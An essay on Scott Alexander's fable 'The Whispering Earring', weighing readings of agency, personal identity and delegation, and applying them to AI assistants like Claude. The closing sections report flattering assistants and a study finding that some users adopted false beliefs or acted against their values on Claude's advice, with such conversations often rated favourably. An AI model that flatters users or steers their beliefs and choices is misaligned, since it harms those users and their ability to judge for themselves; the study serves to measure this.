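# "The Whispering Earring": Scott Alexander's story of perfect advice and lost agency

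## The story, and what its author said it meant

"The Whispering Earring" is a fable of well under a thousand words that Scott Alexander posted on his blog in October 2012. It is about a magic earring whose advice is always better than the wearer's own judgement. People who keep taking the advice end up rich and loved, with most of the thinking part of the brain gone. Readers have disagreed ever since about whether anything bad happened to them, lately with AI assistants in mind. Super Punch, in *scott alexander* (2026), reprinted a joke in which a tech company announces that "at long last" it has created the earring.

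Alexander publishes under his real first and middle names. He wrote Slate Star Codex, which *The New York Times vs. Slate Star Codex* (Sokka shot first, 2021) describes as a popular and influential blog of the rationalists, a loose online community preoccupied with good reasoning and the future of AI. He also writes fiction, and has continued to since moving to the newsletter platform Substack. A fan gathered most of the later pieces into a *printable book of some rationalist creative writing*.

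The story first appeared on LiveJournal, an early blogging site, on 3 October 2012, under the heading "Clarity didn't work, trying mysterianism". The heading sounds like a joke by someone who had already tried to make a point in plain prose, without success. Mysterianism is the view that human beings cannot understand consciousness, but here it seems to mean only writing mysteriously. The original page survives in web archives with its readers' comments, and several other sites host copies of the story. One copy reached Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, in August 2025, and the long thread that followed is also available on the mirror site frontpage.

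The commenters in both years argue about agency, a person's capacity to form their own aims, make their own choices and act on them. The earring affects agency through delegation, which means letting another person or system make a choice one could have made oneself.

### The plot

Scott Alexander's *Clarity didn't work, trying mysterianism* (2012) describes the earring as a little topaz tetrahedron on a thin gold wire. When someone puts it on, it first whispers, "Better for you if you take me off." If the wearer ignores this warning, the earring never repeats it.

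From then on the earring whispers whenever the wearer has a decision to make, always beginning "Better for you if you...". At first it advises only on major decisions, such as whether to become a soldier. As it gets to know the wearer, it speaks more often, and also advises on when to go to sleep and what to eat for breakfast. The breakfast it suggests turns out to be exactly what the wearer wanted that day, even though the wearer hadn't known it.

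Once the earring is completely comfortable with the wearer, it switches to its native language, a very fast series of hisses and clicks that correspond to individual muscle movements. The wearer finds this disconcerting at first but, by the earring's magic, begins to follow it. A typical instruction is now to contract the biceps about thirty-five percent of the way or to articulate the letter p. Each movement is part of a "supernaturally effective plan" for whatever the wearer's goals are at that moment, but Alexander never suggests that the wearer could say what the plan is.

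Through habit, the wearer's muscles start responding to the clicks with no more conscious thought than a person needs to jump at a shout from behind. The earring's behaviour then stops changing, and the wearer goes on to live an abnormally successful life, usually ending up as a rich and much-loved pillar of the community with a large and happy family.

The earring never forces anyone, but the wearer has less and less room to refuse. A person can sleep on a suggestion to pursue a military career, and can at least reconsider one about breakfast, but nobody deliberates over a reflex. Once the earring is directing reflexes, the wearer is no longer delegating in the ordinary sense, because there is no moment at which they hand over a choice.

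A chronicle called the Book of Dark Waves gives the histories of 274 people who wore the earring. It records no wearer who regretted following the earring's advice, or who disobeyed it without regret. Then a sage named Kadmi Rachumion comes to the city of Til Iosophrang. He checks the records, questions all the living wearers, and confirms that the earring's first suggestion was always to take it off. (There is only one earring, so some of these people must have parted with it and lived, but Alexander doesn't explain how.) Kadmi also presses the Priests of Beauty, who prepare the dead for burial. They eventually admit that in dead wearers the neocortex, the outer part of the brain that handles most language, planning and abstract thought, had wasted away, while the lower regions that handle reflexes had grown abnormally large.

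The first of these changes is atrophy, the weakening of an ability, or of the tissue behind it, through lack of use. *Contra The Usual Interpretation Of "The Whispering Earring"* (2026) concedes in an end note that decades of unconsciousness would not reduce a real neocortex to a vestige. The detail is best read as part of the story's magic, a visible sign of how little the wearers had been thinking.

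Kadmi borrows the earring, cuts a hole in his own earlobe and talks with it for two hours in three languages. One of them is Kadhamic, the language of Raikoth, an imaginary island that Alexander had been inventing for years. In Slate Star Codex's *Raikoth* (2013), he describes Kadhamic as designed to make specious arguments difficult or impossible to construct. Alexander doesn't reveal the earring's answers. Kadmi takes it off and recommends that the city lock it in the deepest part of its treasure vaults, where it now lies under a heap of gold.

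The story ends with a commentary by Niderion-nomai. He writes that it is just as well we are foolish, since otherwise we would waste what little freedom we have, and he cites the Book of Cold Rain for the rule that "one must never take the shortest path between two points." According to Micras' *Raikoth* page, a wiki entry about the same invented world, Kadmi wrote that book. If the story shares this background, the maxim comes from the man who had the earring buried.

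### What the guarantee covers

The earring's advice is always better than what the wearer would have come up with alone, but it is not always the best advice possible. It will not necessarily make the wearer a king or help her to "solve the miseries of the world." Alexander writes three times that the earring is always right and twice that it is never wrong, so readers can easily mistake its advice for perfect.

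Advice is "better" if it makes the wearer happier, and the earring serves no other goal. If doing good work would make her happiest, the earring explains how. If she would be happiest doing a half-hearted job and then spending the rest of the day in bed with vague sexual fantasies, it recommends that.

The guarantee is only that the advice will be better than the choice this wearer would have made unaided on this occasion. It sets no minimum standard for either, so if the wearer's judgement got worse, the advice could get worse too and still meet the guarantee. The guarantee would hold even for a wearer who could barely choose at all.

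### The puzzle of the first warning

Every recorded wearer who disobeyed the earring came to regret it. But all 274 wearers disobeyed its first warning by keeping it on. Taken literally, this means they all regretted wearing the earring, which is strange given their enviable lives. If they had nothing to regret, the first warning was wrong, and the earring is not always right.

In the Hacker News thread, the commenter indoordin0saur accepted the literal reading that a rational wearer should always regret having ignored the warning. He thought the misleading phrase was the one about the wearer living a successful life, because at some blurry point the wearer has in effect died and the earring has taken over. This removes the contradiction only by adding a death that Alexander never states.

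A less drastic reading also makes the text consistent. When the earring recommends bread for breakfast, it is choosing between two breakfasts, but when it recommends being taken off, it is choosing between two policies: obeying it from now on, or the wearer choosing for herself. If following advice wears down the wearer's own skill at choosing, the earring can be right about every breakfast and she can still be worse off for always obeying it.

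An example with invented numbers shows how. Suppose a woman faces ten decisions, and happiness is measured in points. Her first choice is worth 10 points if she makes it alone. The value of her next unaided choice rises by one point each time she chooses for herself, because she learns something, and falls by one point each time she obeys the earring, because she gets out of practice. The earring's advice is always worth 12 points.

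| Decision | Earring off from the start | Earring always obeyed | What the obedient wearer would have got alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| 2 | 11 | 12 | 9 |
| 5 | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| 10 | 19 | 12 | 1 |
| All ten together | 145 | 120 | |

Every piece of advice in the third column is right. At the fifth decision the obedient wearer gets 12 points, where her own choice would have brought her 6, and by the tenth trusting her own judgment would be foolish. If she disobeys once and then goes back to obeying, she loses points and gains nothing in return, because she never uses the skill she has regained. Yet the obedient wearer still finishes 25 points behind where she would have been if she had taken the earring off. She would not notice this early on, because obeying keeps her ahead for the first four decisions and the totals are level at 60 points each after the fifth.

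The example also goes some way towards explaining why the warning comes only once. After two obeyed decisions the woman's own skill is down to 8. Taking the earring off at that point would bring her 92 points from the remaining eight decisions, against 96 if she keeps obeying. Removal was good advice at the beginning and has already become bad advice. (The fit isn't exact: after a single obeyed decision she would still do better to take it off, by 117 points to 108, and the earring is silent.)

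On this reading, the earring comments on the policy only in its first warning and takes the policy for granted afterwards. A reader called pktechgirl posted the core of this idea under Scott's story within a day of its appearance. If her decision-making would grow without the earring and stay capped with it, she wrote, "it's no wonder the earring told me to take it off." Thirteen years later, joshkel suggested in the Hacker News thread that the value of practicing choosing may outweigh the harm of the occasional regretted choice. Another commenter there, munificent, proposed judging a strategy over a whole collection of choices, some of which will predictably turn out badly, though nobody can know in advance which.

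This reading fits the text poorly in two respects. First, Alexander calls the wearers' lives abnormally successful, so the reading has to assume that the same people would have been even happier without the earring. He never describes anyone who heeded the warning and could serve as a comparison. Second, the wearers show no regret about keeping the earring on. A wearer on 120 points cannot see the 145 she gave up, so even if keeping it on was a mistake, it isn't clear how she would come to regret it. Perhaps the chronicler didn't count the first warning as advice.

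The Contra essay, whose author thinks the wearer may well survive inside the earring, instead interprets the warning as close to informed consent. On this reading, the earring knows that many people would regard what is coming as the end of them, so it tells them to remove it unless they have agreed to that. The essayist adds that a manipulative device would have lied, which is a good argument against reading the earring as simply malicious. But a warning that doesn't say what the wearer would lose isn't very informative, and the essayist admits that it would fail modern medical standards. The essayist also suspects that someone relaxed about such a transfer might never hear the warning, whereas Kadmi found that every wearer had heard it. The policy reading needs no exceptions, at least for wearers who were going to obey all the time. It is less clear what the earring would whisper to someone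 with a different plan. In 2012 the commenter gjm11 proposed wearing it for a day or two each week, and taking it off for a month if it ever told him to do something for which he could see no plausible reason. He wondered whether the earring would still begin by telling him to take it off, and said that if it did, he would.

### Alexander's replies and his follow-up

Alexander answered a few readers on the day he posted the story. The first commenter said that the earring turns its wearer into a p-zombie, a philosophers' term for an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a conscious person but has no experiences. "I can't be certain you're wrong," he replied, "but I wouldn't expect that."

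Another reader, celandine13, didn't see why it mattered who was living the successful and much-loved life, as long as somebody was. Alexander asked whether she would willingly swallow a parasitic worm that eats her brain, absorbs her goals, connects itself to her nervous system and then lives about the same life she would have lived, only better. He told her to answer selfishly, leaving aside whether the worm might do more for charity. This rules out the reply that the world gains from the exchange and leaves only the question of what the person loses. Together, the two replies suggest that he expected experience of some kind to continue in the wearer, but doubted that this was enough to make the life still hers.

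Other readers disliked how the story made its point. An anonymous commenter told Alexander that if it was an allegory, he might be committing the same "dystopian fallacies" he had complained about in others. The commenter added that a bad argument is easier to get away with in a mysterious parable than in a clear piece. Another reader found the shrunken brains about as subtle as the dystopian convention in which people no longer enjoy classical music.

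Alexander responded with another LiveJournal post, which was online by 7 October. CoopaTroopa quoted its central passage in the Hacker News thread. Alexander's one-sentence explanation of the parable is that it "was about the dangers of becoming too powerful yourself." He denies that it was about the dangers of using technology that isn't "Truly Part Of You", and grants that such a parable would have been the kind of dystopianism he dislikes.

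Hardly anyone would guess this from the plot. kazinator, another Hacker News commenter, pointed out that the same post opens by admitting "well, that parable didn't work", and argued that a parable is about whatever its text supports, regardless of what its author had in mind. In the text, the earring has a mind separate from the wearer's. A person who made equally good decisions with their own brain would use it heavily, and it ought to grow. The worm Alexander chose as an image of what happens to the wearer strengthens the objection, because a worm is an intruder and is hard to see as an image of anyone's own excessive power.

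The closing commentary does support Alexander's account. In it, Niderion writes about "us" rather than the earring or any other device, and says that our foolishness keeps our freedom from going to waste. This could mean that a person who always saw the best thing to do would have nothing left to decide and would act only by correct reflex, whether the knowledge came from an earring or from their own flawless judgement. On that reading, the earring stands for perfected judgement, and the atrophied neocortex shows how little such judgement leaves a person to do. Alexander's other writing also fits his account. Seven months later, on Slate Star Codex, he presented Raikoth, a country whose laws come from computer systems, as a utopia, so his point is unlikely to have been a general distrust of machine advice.

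kazinator doubted that anyone could repair the parable to say what Alexander wanted while keeping the earring as a separate being. A reader in 2012 had already come close by dropping the separate being. Under Scott's original post, ari_rahikkala complained that the brain damage made the earring too easy to refuse, and imagined a pair of "Consequence Glasses" in its place. They alter how things look and taste according to where they lead: a swindler looks like a swindler, a bad career move comes in an annoying voice, salad is delicious. A knob sets the strength anywhere from 0 to 1. The wearer still makes every decision, on better perceptions, and so has much more trouble saying what the glasses take away. That is a good deal nearer to a story about becoming too powerful oneself.

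AndrewDucker, who commented in both years, thought Alexander's distinction between power and technology was weak, since technology is how an average person gets that kind of power. ameliaquining agreed, but replied that worries about language models with anything like current capabilities are about tools that are not truly part of their users, and have little to do with excessive power. If she is right, people who now cite the story against AI assistants are relying on the reading Alexander disowned within a week of posting the story.

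## Whether the wearer loses anything

Most readers take the story as a warning about a wearer who gradually hands her life over to an optimizer, a system that searches for the action that best achieves a given goal. On this reading, her body ends up rich, popular and good to its children, but the woman who put on the earring no longer exists.

One early reader, celandine13, didn't think this would be so bad. Her question about who is living the good life had drawn Alexander's reply about the worm, and she added under his post that if half a brain is enough for such a life, so much the better. She could grant that the wearer is gone and still hold that what counts is that a good life is being lived. That view fits poorly with the earring's advice, which always begins "Better for you". If someone else has taken the wearer's place, there is no longer a "you" for the advice to be better for.

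*Contra The Usual Interpretation Of "The Whispering Earring"* makes the bolder claim that the wearer may never have disappeared. The essay appeared in April 2026 in response to a post by Dentosal about relying on the AI assistant Claude.

### The case that the wearer survives

He begins with the wearers' characters, arguing that the earring serves no foreign goal and that the records mention nobody who became a different sort of person, such as a poet who became a dentist. A device that crudely maximized happiness might have prescribed heroin, and one designed to preserve itself might have founded a cult, but the earring does neither.

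But there is no record that any wearer stayed the same, either. Alexander reports only that they did abnormally well, most of them in the same way, as pillars of the community with large families. Some of the 274 wearers were presumably hermits or malcontents to begin with. If they ended up like the rest, the earring must have found that they would be happier as somebody more sociable.

The commenter uugr, whose version of the usual reading the essayist set out to answer, gave a reason to expect this. Many traits matter to who a person is without being needed for their happiness, and the earring will keep the wearer acting like herself only as long as that makes her happiest. A woman who is gloomy, funny about it, and loyal to a difficult brother might be happier cheerful and estranged from him. If so, the earring will get her there, one correct piece of advice at a time. The essayist can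 fairly say that the story contains no such case, but it hardly describes any individual wearer.

His best argument starts from the fact that the wearers' neocortexes have wasted away. Late in life they still behave coherently, and presumably recognise their friends and remember their children's names. Their brains can no longer support this. So either Alexander wasn't trying to get the physiology right, or the earring now stores the wearer's memories and tastes and does her thinking. If the earring does all this, the essayist says, the story describes something close to a mind upload, the transfer of a mind from a brain to a machine. He compares it to a computer simulation of an abacus. If the simulation gives the same output as the wooden abacus for every possible input, he thinks it would be insane to deny that it is a real abacus.

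The comparison undermines his argument, because the earring fails the abacus test. Alexander stipulates that its advice is always better than the wearer's own judgement. Taken literally, this means the earring never gives the output she would have given. Critics of the essay argued similarly that something that chooses better than a person does is running a different process, and that changing the process is a bigger change than moving the old one to new hardware.

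The essayist replies that the result still looks like the same person, only more competent and less weak-willed, and that defenders of the usual reading now have to explain why the original tissue matters so much. He is probably right that the earring contains a detailed model of the wearer, since it could hardly choose her breakfast without one, but it doesn't follow that the model is her. A scientist who could predict everything an ant will do would not have an ant living in her head. The earring also has a mind of its own, or Kadmi could not have talked with it for two hours. The essayist doesn't discuss what follows if each model really is a person who lives on in the earring, which is that Kadmi may have had many people buried with it under a heap of gold.

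One reader of the essay's Substack version suggested that wearers might become less and less conscious until they have no experiences at all. The essay doesn't rule this out, because all its evidence is about behaviour.

### What Parfit's view would settle

If the earring does run a faithful model of the wearer, whether she has survived depends on whether functional continuity is correct. This is the view that a person survives if their memories, aims and character continue, whatever physical system supports them. The essayist appeals here to the philosopher Derek Parfit.

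In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines travelling to Mars by Teletransporter. A scanner on Earth records the exact state of all his cells while destroying his brain and body, and a machine on Mars builds a replica out of new matter. The replica remembers his life and has the cut on his lip from that morning's shave. Some people believe he has travelled to Mars, and others believe he has died. In a second version, the scanner leaves him alive but with a failing heart, and the replica will outlive him by forty years. Parfit argues that even the dying man should regard having a replica as about as good as ordinary survival.

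Parfit's argument rests on direct links between a person's mental life at different times. Such a link holds when someone remembers an earlier experience, keeps a belief or desire, or carries out an earlier intention. Parfit calls the holding of these links connectedness, which comes in degrees. It is strong if the number of links over any day is at least half the number that hold over a day in the life of nearly every actual person. Continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connectedness, so a woman of eighty can be continuous with the child she once was, even if she has forgotten almost all of her childhood. *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters* (Steuwer, 2020) summarises Parfit's conclusion that Relation R, rather than identity, is what matters for a person's concern about the future. Relation R is a combination of connectedness and continuity, whatever their cause.

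The words "any cause" help the essayist. Normally the cause is a brain that goes on existing, but Parfit thinks other causes would do as well. He compares them to artificial eyes that send the right signals down the optic nerve. People could argue about whether the patient really sees, but what she has is just as good as seeing. If that is right, the shrunken neocortex doesn't show that the wearer has died. For people who think survival requires enough of the original brain, the Priests of Beauty's finding more or less proves that the wearer has died.

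Parfit's view doesn't establish that the wearer survives, though. It makes survival depend on how much of her psychology carries over, which the story leaves out. One of the links he counts, between an intention and the act that carries it out, also looks broken. A late-stage wearer moves because the earring clicks, as part of a plan she probably couldn't describe, so her acts no longer carry out intentions she formed. The essayist could say that her intentions are now inside the earring, but he would then have to explain what makes them hers and not the earring's.

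Slow change is a further problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a wearer keeps 99 percent of her traits each month. Nobody would notice the monthly change, and continuity would never break, but after twenty years only about 9 percent of her original traits would be left. Parfit considers connectedness more important than continuity, so on his view she could still count as the same person after losing most of what matters in survival.

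The essayist answered this in a discussion under another copy of the Contra essay, where he pointed out that he is already closer to the person he was a second ago than to the person he was last week, and that this doesn't bother him. Anyone who demands a closer match from a copy has to explain why they don't mind becoming a new person every few years. Another commenter objected that ordinary change is continuous and copying is not. That seems fair against a Teletransporter, but the earring takes over in stages. A better objection is that the changes have different causes. People normally change because of their decisions, their age or what happens to them, while the wearer changes in whatever direction the earring's search for her happiness leads.

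### Stimulants and muscles

The essayist takes stimulants for ADHD. The drugs help him do what he already wanted to do, and nobody accuses him of outsourcing his true self to them. He thinks the earring likewise makes it easier for people to pursue their goals without changing those goals. He responds to the complaint that it ends up controlling individual muscles by saying that nobody consciously works out the muscle movements for pronouncing a word. An anonymous reader had made a similar point in 2012, saying he would utterly fail to catch a ball if he used only the part of his mind he thinks of as himself.

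These comparisons show that delegation inside one's own head is normal, and that help with self-control needn't replace the person being helped. But a stimulant contains no information about what its user should do. He still has to decide to write the report, and the drug makes it easier to do it. Similarly, a person who speaks decides what to say while lower parts of the brain control the tongue, whereas the earring also decides what to say.

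The essayist also says he endorses his medicated self even when he is off the drugs. This is a good test, but a long-term wearer can't take it, because her neocortex is gone and she has no unaided self left to endorse the aided one. Her lack of regret is therefore weaker evidence than his. Reading the first warning as something like informed consent doesn't help much either, because consent bears on whether the earring wronged her, and people can consent to losing a great deal.

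### Egan's jewel

Since 2012, the earring has reminded several readers of Greg Egan's stories about a device that replaces the brain. In *Learning to Be Me* (Egan 1995), nearly everyone grows up with a small computer in their skull, called the jewel, which receives the same sensations as the brain. A second device, the teacher, compares the jewel's thoughts with the brain's and adjusts the jewel slightly whenever they differ, until they match. Most people "switch" in their early thirties, when surgeons give the jewel control of the body, check for a week that its signals still match the brain's, and then throw the brain away.

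The essayist treats the jewel and the earring as the same kind of thing, but they differ in whose errors get corrected. When the jewel and the brain disagree, the jewel is wrong by definition and the teacher changes it, whereas the wearer is the one who is wrong in a disagreement with the earring. A perfect jewel would leave a coward cowardly and a bad cook bad at cooking. Because the jewel replaces only the brain, it separates two worries that the earring raises together. People who would refuse the jewel care about the brain itself or doubt that a copy has any inner life, but those who would accept the jewel and refuse the earring must be worried about something other than brain tissue.

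Egan's story offers evidence for both sides. The narrator's parents switched three years before they told him, and he had noticed no change. His wife Daphne, who had been terrified of dying, wrote to him after her switch that she was exactly the same person. The letter doesn't reassure him, since a device that had spent decades learning to imitate her would have written the same thing. The earring wearers' contentment is open to the same doubt.

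Then the narrator's teacher breaks down. The narrator means to order apples, but his hand skips to the next item, and when he tries to look down at it his eyes stay on the screen. He discovers that he is the jewel, and that he has only ever seemed to control the body because the teacher kept adjusting his wishes to match the brain's. That first day the body does everything he had planned, including a swim at the beach, yet he experiences it as a living straitjacket. The scene is awkward for anyone who thinks that getting what one wants is enough. The wearer feels nothing like this, perhaps because the habits grew slowly or because nobody is left to feel it.

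The essayist calls the breakdown a particular failure, not the general outcome. Egan's narrator is less sure. He reasons that because brains age and jewels don't, the two must eventually diverge without the teacher, and he suspects that the clinics test for only a week because a longer test would expose this. With a quarter of a million people switching every day, he thinks failures like his can't be very rare.

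### Winning more and playing less

Critics of the essay argued that if Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, copied the moves of the chess engine Stockfish, he would win more games but would be doing less of the playing himself. A reader, Douglas Scheinberg, had made a similar point in 2012. He wrote that he could play better chess by asking a program for every move, but that it would be boring, cheating, or both. He felt the same about video game walkthroughs, because he found it more fun to work things out himself.

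A defender of the earring can reply that it depends what the player wants. Someone who enjoys chess should play it, and someone who only wants to win should use the engine. That is reasonable, but the defender has then conceded that the first player would lose something by copying the engine. Most people would happily let the earring fill in their tax return but would not let it play their favourite game. How much the wearer loses depends on how much of the rest of life people value doing for themselves, as they do a game.

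Another 2012 commenter asked what the earring could do for someone who wants to do the thinking herself, such as a person who wants to solve a Sudoku. Solving the puzzle for her would defeat the purpose. If the earring cared about her happiness, it should go quiet, but in Alexander's story it ends up controlling every wearer's muscles. Unless no wearer has goals like hers, happiness in the story must mean something narrower than getting everything one wants.

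John Stuart Mill thought that choosing was itself part of a good life. In *On Liberty* (1859), he gave three reasons against letting custom decide how to live. The experience behind a custom may be too narrow or badly interpreted. The custom may be sound but not suit the person. And even if a sound custom suits him, following it merely because it is the custom develops none of his distinctively human abilities, because people exercise perception, judgment and even moral preference "only in making a choice." Like muscles, these abilities improve only with use.

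The first two objections don't apply to the earring, because its advice is never wrong and suits the individual wearer, even on what to eat for breakfast. The third still stands, but it loses its usual practical support, because the wearer doesn't need good judgment while the earring's is always better. Mill can still argue that abilities are worth having for their own sake. He allows that a person might be "guided in some good path" without using his judgment, but asks what his comparative worth as a human being would be. He adds that even if machines in human form could build houses and fight battles, it would be a loss to exchange actual people for them, although he found most actual people unimpressive.

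Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, an excerpt from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, reaches a similar conclusion using imaginary devices. The famous one gives people any experience they like while they float in a tank. Nozick thinks most people would refuse to plug in for life, because they want to do things, to be a certain sort of person, and to have contact with something real. The last reason doesn't apply to the earring, whose wearer has a real family that loves her. His less famous "result machine" produces in the world any result its user would have produced. The earring is similar, but its results are better than the wearer's own would have been. For Nozick, the most disturbing thing about all these devices is "their living of our lives for us", and he suggests that perhaps people want to actively live their lives themselves.

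He says "perhaps", and his main evidence is the reader's own reluctance. The essayist suspects that the earring's critics are reluctant because they moralize friction, treating effort and uncertainty as good in themselves when people only ever needed them because they lacked perfect advice. The suspicion has some force, since a dislike of giving up control is useful when advisers are fallible and self-interested, and it could easily outlast its usefulness. But this only explains why people might value choosing even if it had no value of its own. It doesn't show that choosing has no such value, and a chess player can turn down an engine's help while knowing how good its advice is.

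The difficulty remains if a good life means getting what one wants instead of feeling good. Philosophers usually take Nozick's machine to refute hedonism, the theory that only pleasure and pain make a life good or bad for the person living it, but not desire-based theories. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, questions whether desire-based theories escape the objection. Whether the earring gives the wearer what she wants depends on how one describes her desire. If she wanted a good novel to exist with her name on it, she gets her wish, but if she wanted to write a novel, she may not.

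### Two devices that take less

*The Diamond Earrings*, a variation on Alexander's story by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, reverses the roles of wearer and earring. The diamonds hang unguarded in a marketplace and give no advice. Anyone may put one on and whisper commands to it, and for a year it makes the wearer's body carry them out. He may scream for rest, but he keeps working. If he has sworn off meat, the smell of roasting may make him take a longer road home. After a year, an athlete is lean and a scholar has written something nobody can refute, and they collapse in tears at the foot of a pillar. Some soldiers die before they can collect their honours.

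These wearers keep everything that the Contra essay and its critics argue about. Their brains are intact, they are painfully conscious, and they set their own aims. But for a year they can't change their minds. So choosing one's aims once, at the start, isn't enough for agency, because people normally keep learning what their aims require them to give up and whether the original words captured what they wanted. Gwern has Kadmi Rachumion try a diamond too, and this time he leaves the devices where they are, for anyone who chooses to use them. Kadmi is apparently less worried by a year of obeying one's own orders than by a lifetime of good advice.

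The Consequence Glasses, which ari_rahikkala proposed in the comments on Scott's story, take even less from the wearer. They alter her perceptions but leave her to make every choice. At a setting of 0.1, they might only weaken the tricks she is most vulnerable to, so that her worst snacks taste a little stale. ari_rahikkala also argued that refusing the glasses isn't neutral, because everyone's emotions already act as a pair, and evolution tuned them for reproducing in an ancestral environment rather than for happiness in this one.

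The low setting is hard to object to, since it is not very different from having a sensible friend. At the highest setting, a subtler form of Mill's complaint applies. He worried about losing practice "in discerning or in desiring what is best", and if every swindler looks like a swindler to the wearer, she gets no practice in discerning. She still decides, but deciding takes no skill. ari_rahikkala expected her to become dependent on the glasses, with some changes to her brain, and worried that the only way to find out whether to wear them was to put them on and look in a mirror. The glasses would also affect how wearing glasses looks, so the mirror would not help.

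### The premises that decide it

Whether a reader should accept any of these devices depends on what that reader thinks is worth keeping.

| What matters | Egan's jewel | Whispering earring | Diamond earrings | Consequence Glasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original brain | Lost | Largely lost | Kept | Kept, with some changes |
| Memories, aims and character carrying on | Kept | The story doesn't say | Kept | Kept, at least on a low setting |
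| Making one's own choices | Kept, if the jewel is the same person | Lost | Lost for a year | Kept |
| Feeling happy | No change | Gained | Lost for a year | Probably gained |

Someone who cares only about happiness has no reason to refuse the earring if the wearer is still the one who feels it. Anyone who thinks the original brain is essential should refuse the jewel as well, and their disagreement with the essayist really is about personal identity.

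The essayist thinks the verdict on the earring depends mostly on the reader's prior theory of identity, but the row about choices suggests otherwise. A reader could accept everything Parfit says, step into the Teletransporter without hesitation, and still refuse to wear the earring. She would agree that she might survive wearing it, but object that she would have nothing left to decide. To answer her, the essayist would have to show that choosing is only a means to good results. His remarks about friction give a reason to suspect this, but they fall well short of showing it.

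## A person who runs their life through an AI assistant

Dentosal's post about Claude, which prompted the Contra essay, describes a mild real-life version of the wearer. For a couple of months, Dentosal had used a chat with Claude as a diary that replies. Dentosal was finishing jobs put off for years and keeping up new habits. Claude Code, a version of the assistant for programming, did most of the work tasks that used to drag on. Video games, which had taken up eight or more hours a day for most of the winter, were losing their appeal. Spring might explain some of the improvement, since it usually brings Dentosal a burst of energy and then a small burnout in mid-May.

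Whenever Dentosal reports a failure, Claude either says the day went well or suggests one small step to take now. Dentosal has started to think this way without Claude, and predicts that "the aspiring perfectionist within me" will fade. Dentosal is sad about this but thinks the change is well worth it. The commenter uugr feared that the earring would remove this kind of trait. But Dentosal can see the change coming and agree to it, which a late-stage wearer can't do.

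Dentosal has rough rules about what to delegate to Claude, and thinks having it write the post would have been very wrong. Claude may comment on job offers but not choose between them. It may suggest flights but not book them, though only because Dentosal doesn't yet trust any language model to book correctly. Dentosal is fine with asking Claude how to feel about someone's behaviour, having already taken most such ideas from books. Dentosal is least comfortable asking about art, because Claude's interpretations are often plainly better than Dentosal's own.

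Dentosal ends the post by asking whether Claude is like training wheels, which help a person learn to act alone, or whether agency is like a muscle that has to be used. Dentosal suspects a bit of both, wonders if it could be measured, and promises to ask Claude.

Some readers thought there was little to measure. One compared Claude to the coaches and assistants that rich people already employ. Another thought that ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, would have done nearly as well, because Claude's replies were common sense. If so, most of the benefit comes from keeping a diary, and Dentosal has delegated very little.

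### Rules for wearing it part of the time

Another blogger has compared AI companies to merchants in a new market for earrings. Some of the earrings flatter their buyers, and others are released so hastily that they argue with the buyer about what year it is. The best give impressive advice, and the blogger expects their advice to improve once they can read their owners' emails, health records and bank statements. The blogger proposes two tests for whether an earring is worth trusting. It should make the wearer more powerful when she takes it off, and it should eagerly let her throw it away.

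The blogger misremembers the story, though, calling the earring a parasite that doesn't actually help and that floods the wearer with reward signals. In Alexander's version, the advice always helps and the earring doesn't drug anyone. The mistake makes the danger look like fraud, which more honesty from the seller could fix. Alexander's earring fails the first test but would easily pass the second, since its first advice is to take it off, and Kadmi removes it after two hours without any trouble.

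Readers have been proposing rules for partial use since 2012, when gjm11 suggested wearing the earring for a day or two each week. Dentosal instead limits Claude to certain tasks. One of Dentosal's commenters keeps Claude's memory feature off, which limits how much the assistant can learn about its user.

Rationing by task lets a person protect the skills they care about most, but the boundary can move. Dentosal wrote that asking Claude for topics to write about would feel mildly bad, then noticed that just thinking about it while writing that sentence had made it seem more reasonable. gjm11's rule is cruder but harder to erode. It also gives the person regular days to find out what they can still do alone. Anyone applying the blogger's first test would need such days too, because they can learn whether an assistant has made them stronger only by going without it.

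### Delegation and regret

Dentosal is a careful user. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for people who had handed over much more. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The study analysed 1.5 million conversations from Claude's consumer website over one week in December 2025.

By one definition, a person is disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't true to her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. Losing a skill counts only if she needed it to see the world accurately, judge what matters to her or act on that judgement. Someone who owns a GPS can therefore lose the ability to navigate by the stars without being disempowered. The earring's wearer has lost skills she needed for these purposes, so she would presumably count as disempowered however well her life is going.

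A transcript seldom reveals what someone's values are. The researchers therefore mostly measured potential, meaning that a conversation was of a kind that could distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable one rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. More than 95 percent of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, which is a fairly loose standard when there are only four levels. Anthropic gives these approximate rates in its summary of the research:

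| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The bottom row is closest to the story. A moderate rating there means the user regularly delegates significant but isolated decisions, and a severe rating means she outsources many decisions in different parts of life. People apparently do the first fairly often and the second very rarely. Ratings varied widely by topic, with about 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showing moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1 percent of those on software development.

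A few of the severe cases closely resemble Alexander's story. Some users had Claude write their romantic messages word for word, with emojis and instructions to wait three or four hours before sending. Others consulted it before nearly every action, asking things like "should I shower or eat first". (The quotations are illustrative, because a language model summarised the cases to protect privacy.) These users generally asked Claude for this guidance, whereas the earring volunteers its advice.

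Unlike the earring's wearers, who never regretted obeying it, some Claude users regretted following Claude's advice. The researchers found signs in about 1 in 5,600 conversations that a user had acted against their own values on Claude's advice. In one group, about fifty users had sent partners, relatives or exes messages that Claude had drafted or coached, and many later said things like "it wasn't me". Signs that a user had adopted a false belief and acted on it were more common, appearing in about 1 in 2,100 conversations, and most of those users kept believing it.

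Sharma and colleagues also examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got more thumbs up than average. Approval fell below average when users seemed to have acted against their values, but stayed above average when they seemed to have adopted false beliefs. A person's satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that an assistant has helped them, which is another reason not to make too much of the wearers' contentment.

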